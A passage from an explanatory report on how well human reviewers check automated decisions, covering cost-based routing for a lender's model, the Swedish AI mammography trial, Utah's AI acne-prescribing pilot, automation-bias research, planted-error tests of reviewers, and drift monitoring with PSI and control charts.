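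For high-impact decisions, a short delay on busy days is usually better than lowering the threshold or asking reviewers to hurry. Lowering the threshold would shorten the queue, but an applicant's chance of a human check would then depend on the day they applied. Hurrying reviewers is worse, because it raises *h* without anyone noticing. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft Utah law on medical AI that would not count a check as meaningful review if the clinician had too many outputs or too little time to judge the one being checked.

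### Routing by consequence

Errors in opposite directions rarely cost the same. Take the lender's repayment model, where *p* now stands for an applicant's probability of repaying. If a default costs $4,000, a lost good loan costs $1,000 and reviewers err on 15% of cases, the expected costs are:

- Approve: (1 − *p*) × 4,000
- Refuse: *p* × 1,000
- Review: 20 + 0.15 × [(1 − *p*) × 4,000 + *p* × 1,000]

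Review is the cheapest option for applicants with a repayment probability between 43% and 95%. The lender would approve everyone above that range automatically and refuse everyone below it.

These figures count only the lender's losses. If a false refusal also does $3,000 of harm to the applicant, the range for review becomes 15.5% to 84.5%. The lender would then send many applicants to a human reviewer instead of refusing them automatically, and would automatically approve some it would otherwise have sent to review. Counting the harm a default does to the borrower would raise the upper limit again.

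*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a method that is useful when nobody can agree on how serious each type of error is. The method sets a separate limit for each class on how many cases the system may leave undecided.

A blunter policy is to review every refusal. The FHA's mortgage scorecard already works roughly this way, since any application that does not get "Accept" goes to a human underwriter. This policy does not depend on a calibrated score, and it gives every refused applicant a chance to have a mixed-up credit file corrected.

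Version A would refuse about 22,000 applicants a year, 6,000 of whom would have repaid. If reviewers reversed 60% of those 6,000 refusals but also approved 5% of the 16,000 applicants who would default, the lender would gain $3.6 million from 3,600 good loans, lose $3.2 million on 800 defaults and pay $440,000 for the reviews. It would roughly break even, so the case for reviewing refusals depends on whether the benefit to the 3,600 people who get loans they can repay outweighs the harm to the 800 who default. If reviewers approved 10% of the applicants who would default, the policy would be hard to defend. Reviewing refusals also wouldn't correct version A's 4,000 false approvals.

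### Checking a random sample of automated cases

Sending only low-confidence cases to reviewers misses the errors a model makes with high confidence. If a bank redesigns its statements, the model that reads them might start to mistake the closing balance for the monthly income, with 99% confidence. None of these statements would reach a reviewer, so the review queue would look the same as before and the developers couldn't learn about the fault from reviewers' corrections. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* deals with the same limitation, because its system gets human feedback only on the cases it sends to people.

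The remedy is to have people check a random sample of the automated cases. If the true error rate is *q*, the chance of finding no errors in 300 cases is (1 − *q*)^300, which falls to 5% when *q* is about 1%. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is therefore about 1% if the sample contains no errors. For an error-free sample of *n* cases, this bound is approximately 3/*n*. For the lender's 60,000 automated statements, an error-free sample of 300 is still compatible with up to 600 errors a year, but checking it costs only $6,000.

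That bound assumes that the checkers notice every error in the sample. If they miss half the errors, the bound doubles to 2%. Checkers should therefore work out the income themselves before they see the model's figure.

As in release tests, small groups need extra cases. If 5% of statements come from a particular bank, a sample of 300 contains about 15 of them. Even if all 15 results are correct, the error rate for that bank could be as high as 18%. The lender should choose the extra cases at random within each group and allow for the different sampling rates when it calculates the overall error rate.

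Loan decisions need samples of refusals above all, because repayment records never reveal a false refusal.

### Sweden's mammography trial

The best evidence on case routing in a high-impact setting comes from breast screening. In the Swedish programme, two radiologists normally read each scan. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or AI-supported reading. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that in the AI group, one radiologist read scans with a low or intermediate risk score and two read high-risk scans. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

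*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the scans in the AI group went to a single radiologist. That works out to 1.1 readings per scan instead of two, a 45% reduction. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports a measured reduction in reading work of 44.2%.

| Result | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
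| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers that doctors diagnose after screening did not detect them, either before the next round or within two years of the last one. They were the trial's main outcome because a routing rule that left too many scans to one reader would probably produce more of them. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported a 12% reduction in later diagnoses. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial does not establish a reduction. It does show that the AI group was not much worse off, because 18% is below the 20% increase that the researchers had decided beforehand to accept.

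The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but most of it comes from extra cancers found at screening. Radiologists in the AI group found 1.4 more per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers might have been found at the next screening or never have caused harm. However, sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, so harmless findings are unlikely to explain the whole gain.

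Women were randomly assigned to AI-supported reading, so the trial can show the effect of replacing a screening programme's whole procedure. It cannot separate the effect of routing from the effect of the help with detection. A single radiologist without that help might have missed more cancers. Testing this would require a third group in which the score only set the number of readers. The trial also does not support clearing scans without a human reader, because at least one radiologist read every scan.

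Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, used a design that makes routing rules easier to compare. The AI scored each scan independently, and two radiologists read it without seeing the AI's result. If the score was above a set level, the scan went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had selected it. The researchers could therefore compare several combinations of readers on the same women. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI found at least about as many cancers as two radiologists. The study's design could also catch some errors that both radiologists made, but it didn't reduce their reading work during the study.

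### Utah's acne pilot

In Utah, the amount of review depends on how many patients an AI system has already treated. Nolla Health, a New York company, began a one-year pilot there on 5 October 2026 in which AI prescribes acne treatment to adults. Patients answer questions and scan their faces with a phone. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that the system can select only from preapproved treatments and does not cover severe acne or oral drugs. These limits also route cases by consequence, because clinicians keep the riskier treatments regardless of the model's confidence score.

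ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's account of the three stages.

| Stage | Patients | Physician review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it | Four weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician checks every case afterwards, at least weekly | Eight weeks |
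| 3 | Later patients | A physician checks a 10% sample each month, and every escalation or side effect | Not stated |

ASCO AI in Oncology describes a single physician in stage 1, daily checks in stage 2 and weekly samples in stage 3. The main change is the same in both accounts: from stage 2 onwards, the patient gets the prescription before any physician sees it.

To move to the next stage, the company needs at least 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state of Utah. The pilot's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also requires all parties to sign any change to the safety protocol. It says that the state is not endorsing the product.

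Staged review is a good way to limit harm from an unfamiliar system, but stage 1 provides little statistical evidence. If physicians agree with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the 95% interval for the true agreement rate runs from 89% to 98%. If none of the 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. With 500 patients and no such events, it could still be as high as 0.6%. Serious reactions to creams for mild acne should be much rarer than that, so seeing none would not show that the system prescribes as safely as a doctor.

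In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's medical adviser said the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. The company also reports that clinicians agreed with over 96% of its recommendations in real cases. Their agreement doesn't establish that the recommendations were right, because a physician who sees the AI's proposal first may accept a reasonable treatment without asking whether another would be better, and the photographs may mislead both the physician and the AI. The pilot also has no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients' skin improves more or less than under ordinary care. Randomly assigning some applicants to a telehealth doctor would provide that comparison.

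The 10% sample in stage 3 also provides weak evidence when there are few prescriptions. With 200 prescriptions a month, a physician would check 20, and finding no errors would be compatible with an error rate of up to 14%. A fixed minimum, such as 300 cases per quarter, would be more informative at low volumes.

Utah's draft law, published seven weeks after the pilot began, would not count sampling or checks after the patient has received the output as meaningful review. By that standard, only stage 1 has meaningful review, and the later stages are better described as automated prescribing with an audit. That can be reasonable for mild acne, because a physician who finds a mistake a week later can usually change the cream. It would be much harder to justify for a drug that can cause serious harm with the first dose.

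## Do human reviewers catch the model's mistakes?

Human reviewers catch some of a model's mistakes, but in most experiments they also miss many and change some correct outputs. The lender's routing rule assumed that reviewers get 5% or 15% of cases wrong. The lender can't use another organisation's error rate, because results vary too much. For example, some child-welfare workers corrected many faulty scores, while radiologists in one experiment got most scans wrong when the suggested answer was wrong.

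Reviewers can trust a model too much, following its output when other evidence should have changed the decision (automation bias). They can also trust it too little, rejecting its advice after seeing it make errors, even if it is more accurate than they are (algorithm aversion).

Many governments rely on reviewers anyway. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and argued that most research contradicts their assumption that people can catch a model's mistakes. Twenty of the policies restricted only decisions made with no human involvement, so an agency could comply by having someone approve everything. Green also argued that even when reviewers are free to override a model, they usually do so in harmful ways. The evidence supports this claim in some settings but not in others.

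### Following a wrong suggestion

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The researchers made up a suggested rating for each mammogram, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

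| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these scans wrong. The experiment is good evidence that a suggestion can lead experts away from the right answer. It does not show how often this happens in hospitals, where a product that was wrong on 30% of scans would probably not stay in use for long.

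In another medical experiment, Wang and colleagues (2023) had 40 clinicians look for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans with and without AI. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, a paper on liability law, reports that automation bias caused 45.5% of the clinicians' errors with AI assistance. That figure is a share of the errors, so it doesn't show whether the AI reduced them overall. Suppose clinicians misread 100 of 1,000 scans without AI. If they misread 55 with AI, 25 of them because they followed a wrong suggestion, automation bias would account for 45.5% of the errors even though the AI had nearly halved the total. If they misread 220 with AI, 100 of them because of wrong suggestions, the share would be the same but the AI would have more than doubled the errors.

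### Knowing when to trust a model

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked 554 people, recruited online, to estimate the chance that arrested defendants would be rearrested or miss their trial if released. Courts had released all of these defendants, so the researchers knew the outcomes. Some participants also saw a risk model's estimate. Those participants' own estimates were less accurate than the model's, and the more confident participants did worse. When the model's estimate pointed to a higher risk, participants raised their own estimates 25.9% more for Black defendants than for white ones.

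A larger experiment, which Green and Chen describe in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, compared several ways of presenting the model. It had 1,156 people judge pretrial cases and 732 judge real loans, with 40 cases each. Each estimate earned a score of

1 − (estimate − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a default and 0 for a repaid loan. An estimate of 20% risk scores 0.96 if the borrower repays and 0.36 if the borrower defaults.

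| How participants worked | Average score, pretrial | Average score, loans |
|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Saw the model's estimate | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Gave their own estimate, saw the model's, then could revise | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Saw the model's estimate and learned the outcome after each case | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Model alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

The model made people more accurate, but when they changed its estimates, they made them worse on average. Participants could not tell how accurate the model had been on their cases, no matter how the researchers presented it. In three of the five pretrial arrangements, they relied on it less when its predictions were better.

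These results do not transfer directly to professionals. The participants were amateurs who saw little information that the model had not already used, so they had almost no basis for correcting it. The experiments still show that giving someone the final say does not by itself create a useful check on the model.

### Better than people, worse than the model

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. It expressed each difference in standard deviations to compare tests with different scoring. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

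The average combines opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made results worse than the AI's by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same interface for different tasks, and the AI was right 73% of the time in both sorting bird photographs and spotting fake hotel reviews. People were right 81% of the time on the photographs, and the two together 90%. On the reviews, people were right 55% of the time, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. That fits these results, though the experiments were not designed to test it.

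The pattern also holds for generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people working with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, and results differed widely between studies. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, so some of the extracted figures may be wrong.

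To know whether review helps, an organisation therefore has to measure the model alone as well as people alone. If it compares reviewed decisions only with unaided human ones, a good model can make poor review look successful. The lender should keep reviewers away from cases the model handles better than they do. Most of the experiments in the 2024 analysis gave people the final decision, and only three divided the work between person and AI in advance. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though these studies may also have differed in other ways.

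### Workers who corrected wrong scores

The best evidence for human review comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each family's risk from 1 to 20. The county later discovered that the software had sometimes filled in zeros for data it should have looked up, so some scores were wrong.

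*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares recalculated scores with what workers did, using data on 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. Among reports that showed a score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. The workers had evidently noticed something that the displayed score did not reflect.

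Workers were not as good at correcting scores that were too high. The tool marked the reports it scored as riskiest for mandatory investigation, which a worker could decline only with a supervisor's approval. Workers were more likely to set aside a mistaken mark than a correct one, but they still investigated 57% of the reports marked by mistake, compared with 66% of all marked reports.

The outcomes of the investigations suggest that many of the corrections were right. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county offered services to more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the rest. But nobody knows what an investigation would have found in the families that workers decided not to investigate. The recalculated score is also only a better-informed prediction, and most of the faulty scores were close to the correct ones.

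De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two main reasons for the workers' success. The workers heard the call and could open the county's records, which still held the correct data. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The study could not test either explanation. The second is worrying because new staff will never have worked without the score.

### Judges who often disagree

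Many American judges, by contrast, depart from the model's recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied the introduction of risk scores in sentencing. The scores influenced judges. In a talk on an earlier version of the study, Doleac (2019) reported that a score just above the low-risk cut-off raised a defendant's chance of incarceration by six to seven percentage points. But judges also used their discretion widely, and the scores led to no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

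Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review research on judges and find no sign that they rely too heavily on such tools. Their evidence includes the first randomised field trial of risk scores in court, with 1,891 cases. Judges who received a pretrial recommendation followed it 70% of the time, but they misjudged who would reoffend about as often as judges who did not receive one. In Stevenson and Doleac's data, the scores' influence declined over time. The review is not systematic, and most of its evidence comes from a few American tools.

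Judges who don't over-rely on the model may still miss its errors. A judge who ignored every recommendation, for example, would show no automation bias but would correct nothing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that the sentencing judges were more lenient than the algorithm recommended towards some groups, depending on age, marital status and employment, and gave Black defendants longer sentences. Some of that leniency may be deliberate, since a judge may think a young offender deserves a shorter sentence despite a higher risk. The harsher treatment of Black defendants looks more like bias.

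The same review describes a study by Angelova and colleagues in which a minority of 62 judges used their discretion to make better pretrial decisions than the algorithm. These judges paid attention to aggravating circumstances and violent charges. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although this was a weak predictor of misconduct.

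### Why the results differ

Whether reviewers catch a model's mistakes depends largely on what they know. Green and Chen's participants had hardly any information beyond the model's inputs, whereas the child-welfare workers had the call and the correct records. A lender's reviewer likewise needs to see the original bank statement, not just a score and a summary, to notice that the model mistook the closing balance for income.

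Access to the evidence is not enough, though, because the radiologists could see every scan and still followed wrong suggestions. The type of task may also matter. A suggested rating answers the radiologist's whole question, so it is easy to accept, while a risk score leaves the call worker to decide whether the family needs a visit. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that most research on automation bias comes from tasks such as flying and diagnosis, where the person could in principle find the right answer. Algorithm aversion appears more often in predictions about what people will do, where even a perfect reviewer will sometimes be wrong.

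In a study of bail decisions, Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that an algorithm's recommendations can change judges' decisions by shifting their incentives as well as by providing information. For example, a judge may expect less blame for releasing someone if the algorithm recommended release. Judges also differed in how often they followed recommendations, so lenient recommendations widened the gap in bail terms between Black and white defendants with the same score.

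### Low scorers get less attention

Reviewers may also never look at the cases where the errors are. In its work on automated recruitment, the UK's ICO found that hiring managers concentrated on high scorers and rejected low scorers with little or no review. Most employers had told the regulator that their tools only supported decisions, because managers looked at the scores and chose the candidates.

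In one of the regulator's case studies, the tool marks candidates green, amber or red. Managers are trained to review everyone, and they can read each candidate's answers. They review the green candidates first, look at some of the amber ones and glance at the red ones before rejecting them. The regulator counts these rejections as solely automated decisions even though a manager clicked the button to reject each candidate. It also cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

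The ICO did not publish how many employers worked this way or how many good candidates they lost. Suppose a tool marks 500 of 1,000 candidates red, and a careful reader would have shortlisted 25 of those 500. Managers who never read the red applications would lose all 25. They might still reject half of the 200 green candidates, which would look like active review in the employer's records. The lender would make the same mistake if its staff read mostly approved applications.

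### What makes review better

Asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the score has the best experimental support. In Green and Chen's loan experiment, it raised participants' average performance score from 0.802 to 0.813, closing about half the gap to the model's 0.823. In the pretrial experiment, it also cut the racial gap in the influence of higher scores by 81.5%. Part of the improvement came from practice, since participants' first estimates got better after they saw the model's answers on other cases. The effect was small, though, and the participants were not professionals. The measure takes little extra work, so the lender should try it, and could also use the recorded first judgements to see how often the score changes a reviewer's mind.

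Time per case clearly matters, but the evidence doesn't show how much is enough. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades on two exercises with 41 student answers each. That is under 15 seconds per answer, and participants found checking each one ineffective and frustrating. The lender could find its own figure by randomly assigning reviewers either five or ten minutes per statement. With 200 known errors in each group, it would have a better than 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share caught from 60% to 74%.

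Reviewers can correct the model's mistakes only if they have the authority to change the result. The child-welfare workers used that authority even when they needed a supervisor's approval, but the judges' decisions show that authority alone does not improve outcomes. Requiring written reasons only for overrides makes it easier to agree with the model, so the lender could ask for a short reason whether the reviewer agrees or disagrees.

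An independent second review should catch more errors, but the gain is limited because reviewers tend to miss the same difficult cases. If each reviewer misses 40% of errors and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 16%, so together they catch 84%. Suppose instead that half of the errors are easy, with a 95% chance that a reviewer catches each one, and half are hard, with a 25% chance. One reviewer still catches 60% of all errors, but two catch only 72%. The second reviewer must not see the first one's decision, which may influence them as much as a model's suggestion would. The Swedish breast-screening trials did not measure how many of the AI's errors a second independent reader corrects.

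Training has a mixed record. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the machine. In Green and Chen's experiments, telling people the outcome after every case made their predictions worse than those of people who saw only the model's estimate. Many began to predict 0% or 100%, as if one default proved that the loan had been certain to fail. Training on known types of error may work better. For example, reviewers could be shown ten statements on which the model counted transfers between a customer's own accounts as wages. A test on new cases should show an improvement before anyone relies on this training.

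*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of AI weakens the skills reviewers need, and that people stop reading approval requests when they are frequent. It recommends rotating staff, teaching them to recognise fatigue and preserving their skills. The argument is based on earlier research, and the paper does not test these remedies. The lender could follow the advice on skills at little expense by having reviewers work out some incomes without the model each week.

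Explanations of the model's output are a popular but unreliable remedy. The 2024 meta-analysis found that they had no significant effect. In the 2026 meta-analysis, studies with explanations showed larger gains over people alone, but that comparison was exploratory. Explanations did not improve accuracy in Green and Chen's experiments, and Green cites other experiments in which explanations increased people's trust in wrong advice.

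### Testing reviewers with planted errors

The most direct way to measure how often reviewers catch the model's mistakes is to give them cases with known errors. The lender could copy 500 old statements whose true incomes it knows, replace the model's figure with a wrong one on 50 of them, and mix all 500 into the normal queue. Reviewers should know that such tests take place but not which cases are tests. The copies must not lead to a decision about a real applicant.

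If reviewers catch 30 of the 50 planted errors, the detection rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 46% to 72%. The false-change rate is just as important. If reviewers wrongly change 9 of the 450 correct figures, that rate is 2%.

These two rates replace the single reviewer error rate in the lender's earlier calculation. At a threshold of 93%, reviewers see 40,000 statements a year, of which 8,800 have a wrong figure. They would miss 3,520 of these and introduce errors into 624 correct ones, so about 10% of reviewed statements would end up wrong instead of the assumed 5%. Including unreviewed statements, the lender would have about 5,300 wrong figures a year instead of 3,200. Review would still be worthwhile, because it would cost $800,000 and remove about 4,700 errors that cost $1,000 each.

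The test also gives a better routing rule. If *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-change rate, *R* the price of a review and *E* the cost of an error, review pays when the model's confidence *p* satisfies

*p* < (*d* − *R*/*E*) / (*d* + *f*)

With the lender's figures, the threshold is 93.5%. It would be about 92% if the true detection rate were 46% and about 95% if it were 72%. Fifty planted errors are therefore enough to set the threshold, but not to predict the yearly number of missed errors, which could be from about 2,400 to 4,700. With 200 planted errors and the same detection rate, the interval for the detection rate would narrow to between 53% and 67%.

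Results for individual reviewers are much less certain. If five people each get 10 planted errors and one of them catches six, the interval for that person's catch rate runs from 31% to 83%. The lender can use such results to choose training topics, but not to rank its staff.

Planted errors also need to resemble real ones. A monthly income of $40,000 on a cleaner's statement is easy to notice, and a test full of such errors would make review look better than it is. The lender should copy the types of error it has found in its random samples, in similar proportions. It should also spread the test over several months, because reviewers may look harder if errors suddenly become common. Even then, the test can't show whether reviewers catch types of error that nobody has discovered yet.

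### What an override rate leaves out

Organisations often report how frequently reviewers override the model, because the figure is easy to collect. That figure alone does not show whether review works. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 yes-or-no decisions.

| Reviewer | Overrides | Errors corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 100 | 80 | 20 | 40 |
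| Picks cases at random | 100 | 10 | 90 | 180 |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The first two reviewers override the model equally often, but one removes most of the errors and the other nearly doubles them. A low override rate is also ambiguous, since reviewers may be inattentive or the model may usually be right. Green criticises official guidance that treats too much agreement with the model as a sign of automated decision-making, because pushing reviewers to disagree more often can make decisions worse.

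The lender therefore has to find out which overrides were right, both approvals and refusals. When a reviewer approves someone the model refused, the lender later sees whether the borrower repays. Given the lender's costs, these overrides make money only if more than 80% of the borrowers repay. In the earlier example, where reviewers checked every refusal, about 82% did.

When a reviewer refuses an applicant whom the model approved, the lender can't observe whether that person would have repaid. The lender could have a second person judge a sample of these cases without seeing either earlier decision. A stronger test would be to let the model's approval stand in a small random sample. If more than 20% of those borrowers default, the reviewers' refusals were saving the lender money. The lender loses money on this test when the reviewers are right, and the test is unsuitable where a wrong approval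 could seriously hurt someone.

Comparing reviewers can also help. Suppose the lender sends 1,000 refused applications, chosen at random, to each of two reviewers. The strict reviewer approves 200, of whom 20 default, and the lenient one approves 400, of whom 60 default. The 200 extra approvals added 40 defaults, a rate of 20%, so they roughly broke even. This works only if the lenient reviewer would also have approved nearly everyone the strict one did. Researchers use similar comparisons between lenient and strict judges to estimate what would have happened if a court had released people it kept in jail.

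When a reviewer confirms a wrong refusal, there is no override to reveal the mistake, so the lender should also have a second reader check a random sample of confirmed decisions.

### Justifying the model first

Green argues that institutions should stop relying on reviewers to resolve doubts about a model. Doing so can make a bad system look safe and shift the blame to the staff who operate it. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. Yet police leaders had decided to use the system, and the chief had admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time.

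Green proposes that a government agency justify a model in a written report, which the public would have to review and approve before the agency could use the model. The agency would first ask whether this use of a model is acceptable, how much the decision depends on individual judgement and how trustworthy the model is. If the decision follows clear rules and the model is reliable, the agency may automate most of it. If the decision needs much judgement and the model is unreliable, people should decide alone. In the mixed cases, people should also decide alone unless tests show that the model improves their decisions. Any plan for human review would need experimental evidence that it works with that model.

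In more recent work, researchers agree with much of this diagnosis but put more hope in better-designed review. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose dividing oversight into layers. One person checks individual outputs as they appear, another looks for problems across many cases, and a third enforces legal and contractual duties. This answers part of Green's criticism, because someone who studies thousands of decisions can find a bias that no reviewer could see in a single file. Faas and colleagues cite a proposal by Sterz and colleagues that an overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge, control over their own actions and the motivation to do the job properly. Both proposals set out sensible conditions, but neither is evidence that reviewers who meet them will catch enough errors.

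The child-welfare study is a more serious challenge to Green. Green acknowledges it but points to other evidence that a model's errors make expert judgements worse. Allegheny's software fault affected scores in live use, so people could have missed it even if they had written a careful justification beforehand. The workers limited the damage because they had other information and permission to act on it. This is a good reason to keep capable reviewers after a model has passed every test, and Green does not propose removing them.

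Advance justification also takes time, and people remain subject to the existing process in the meantime, even though its errors may be worse. Green replies that an agency can improve a process in other ways while it waits. Public approval is harder to apply to a private lender, which has no voters to consult. The lender could still adopt the most useful part of the proposal by having its independent approver refuse any version that depends on human review until the lender's reviewers have passed a planted-error test with that version.

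## How are scores tracked as the data and the model change?

Every figure the lender has collected, from version B's accuracy to the reviewers' detection rate, describes only the period when staff measured it. Later, the applicants may change, borrowers with similar files may start to repay less often, or someone may change the model. Score tracking should reveal such changes early and help staff find the cause, because a broken data feed and a recession need different responses.

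### Three kinds of drift

*Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) distinguishes three kinds of drift. Here, *X* is what the lender knows about an applicant, and *Y* is whether the applicant repays.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(*X*), changes, but the chance of repayment for a given file, P(*Y* | *X*), does not. This happens if the lender advertises to the self-employed and more of them apply. In a prior probability shift, the frequency of outcomes, P(*Y*), changes, but good borrowers and defaulters each look the way they did before, P(*X* | *Y*). In a concept shift, the relation between inputs and outcomes, P(*Y* | *X*), changes. A steady job at the local car plant may be a good sign until the plant announces that it will close, and a bad sign after that.

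A covariate shift alone does not change which applicants the lender should approve. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) notes that some researchers therefore call it virtual drift. The model can still get worse, because it may have learned little about a kind of applicant who used to be rare.

The lender can correct a pure prior probability shift with arithmetic. An applicant with a 90% chance of repaying has odds of 9 to 1. If a recession lowers the share of all applicants who would repay from 80% to 70%, the overall odds fall from 4 to 2.33, and every applicant's odds fall by the same factor. The applicant who had a 90% chance now has odds of 5.25 to 1, or a chance of 84%. To keep approving only people with a true chance above 80%, the lender would have to raise its threshold on the old scores to about 87%.

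To correct for a concept shift, the lender needs recent outcomes and usually a retrained model. A real recession would probably cause concept shift too, because it hits some industries harder than others. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) points out that a change in one of these distributions always brings a change in at least one other, so staff will rarely see one kind of drift alone.

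### The population stability index

Inputs are the easiest thing to watch, because the lender has them on the day an application arrives. Lenders commonly use the population stability index, which du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, call "something of an industry standard". It divides applicants into bands and compares each band's current share with its share when the developers built the model:

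PSI = Σ (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share)

Suppose 20% of applicants had low incomes, 50% middle incomes and 30% high incomes when the lender built its model, and the shares are now 30%, 50% and 20%. The low and high bands each add 0.1 × ln(1.5), or about 0.04, and the middle band adds nothing, so the index is about 0.08. *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022) gives the customary thresholds, under which an index below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and above 0.25 a substantial one. Because 0.08 is below 0.1, the lender would do nothing under this rule.

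The change could still be expensive. If 40% of low-income applicants, 18% of middle-income applicants and 10% of high-income applicants would default, the share of all applicants who would default rises from 20% to 23%, or 3,000 more people a year. Version A approves about a fifth of the applicants who would default, so the lender would make about 600 more bad loans a year. The same shift in something unrelated to default, such as the device people use to apply, would also give an index of 0.08 but wouldn't cost the lender anything.

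The usual levels also don't change with sample size. With ten bands and 100 applicants, the index averages about 0.09 even if nothing has changed, and it exceeds 0.1 about a third of the time. The simulation study shifted one input so that its index was above 0.25 on average, but 27.5% of the simulated samples gave a value below 0.25.

Significance tests have the opposite problem. The lender receives about 8,300 applications a month, enough to make a move from 20/50/30 to 21/50/29 statistically significant even though the index is below 0.001. Du Pisanie and colleagues discuss both weaknesses and suggest, among other measures, the overlap between the old and new distributions, which is 90% for the lender's income bands. This is easier to understand than an index of 0.08, but someone still has to decide how much overlap is enough. It is better to base alerts on the estimated effect on decisions,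 such as the 600 extra bad loans.

An alert also does not show what caused it. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a model treats customers with more than two recent credit enquiries as high risk. A new credit company enters the market and runs a credit check on everyone for marketing. This adds an enquiry to each person's file, so the model rates many people as riskier although nobody's finances have changed. Two shifts can also cancel each other out in the average score, so the lender should track each input separately. No measure of the inputs would detect the trouble at the car plant, because the workers' files look the same as before.

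### Control charts

The lender has to count errors to find out whether drift is causing them. Suppose that each month staff randomly choose 400 applications, including ones that reviewers have already handled, and check the income figure in each against the original documents. They normally find a wrong figure in about 5% of the applications, close to the rate that the planted-error test implied.

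Some months will be worse by chance. A control chart plots the monthly rate against a limit that chance alone should rarely exceed. The formula in University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart* sets the upper limit three standard deviations (three sigma) above the normal rate:

upper limit = *p* + 3 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here *p* is the normal error rate and *n* is the number of cases checked. The lender's standard deviation is 1.09 percentage points, so its limit is about 8.3%. The lender usually has 20 errors a month, and 34 would trigger an alarm.

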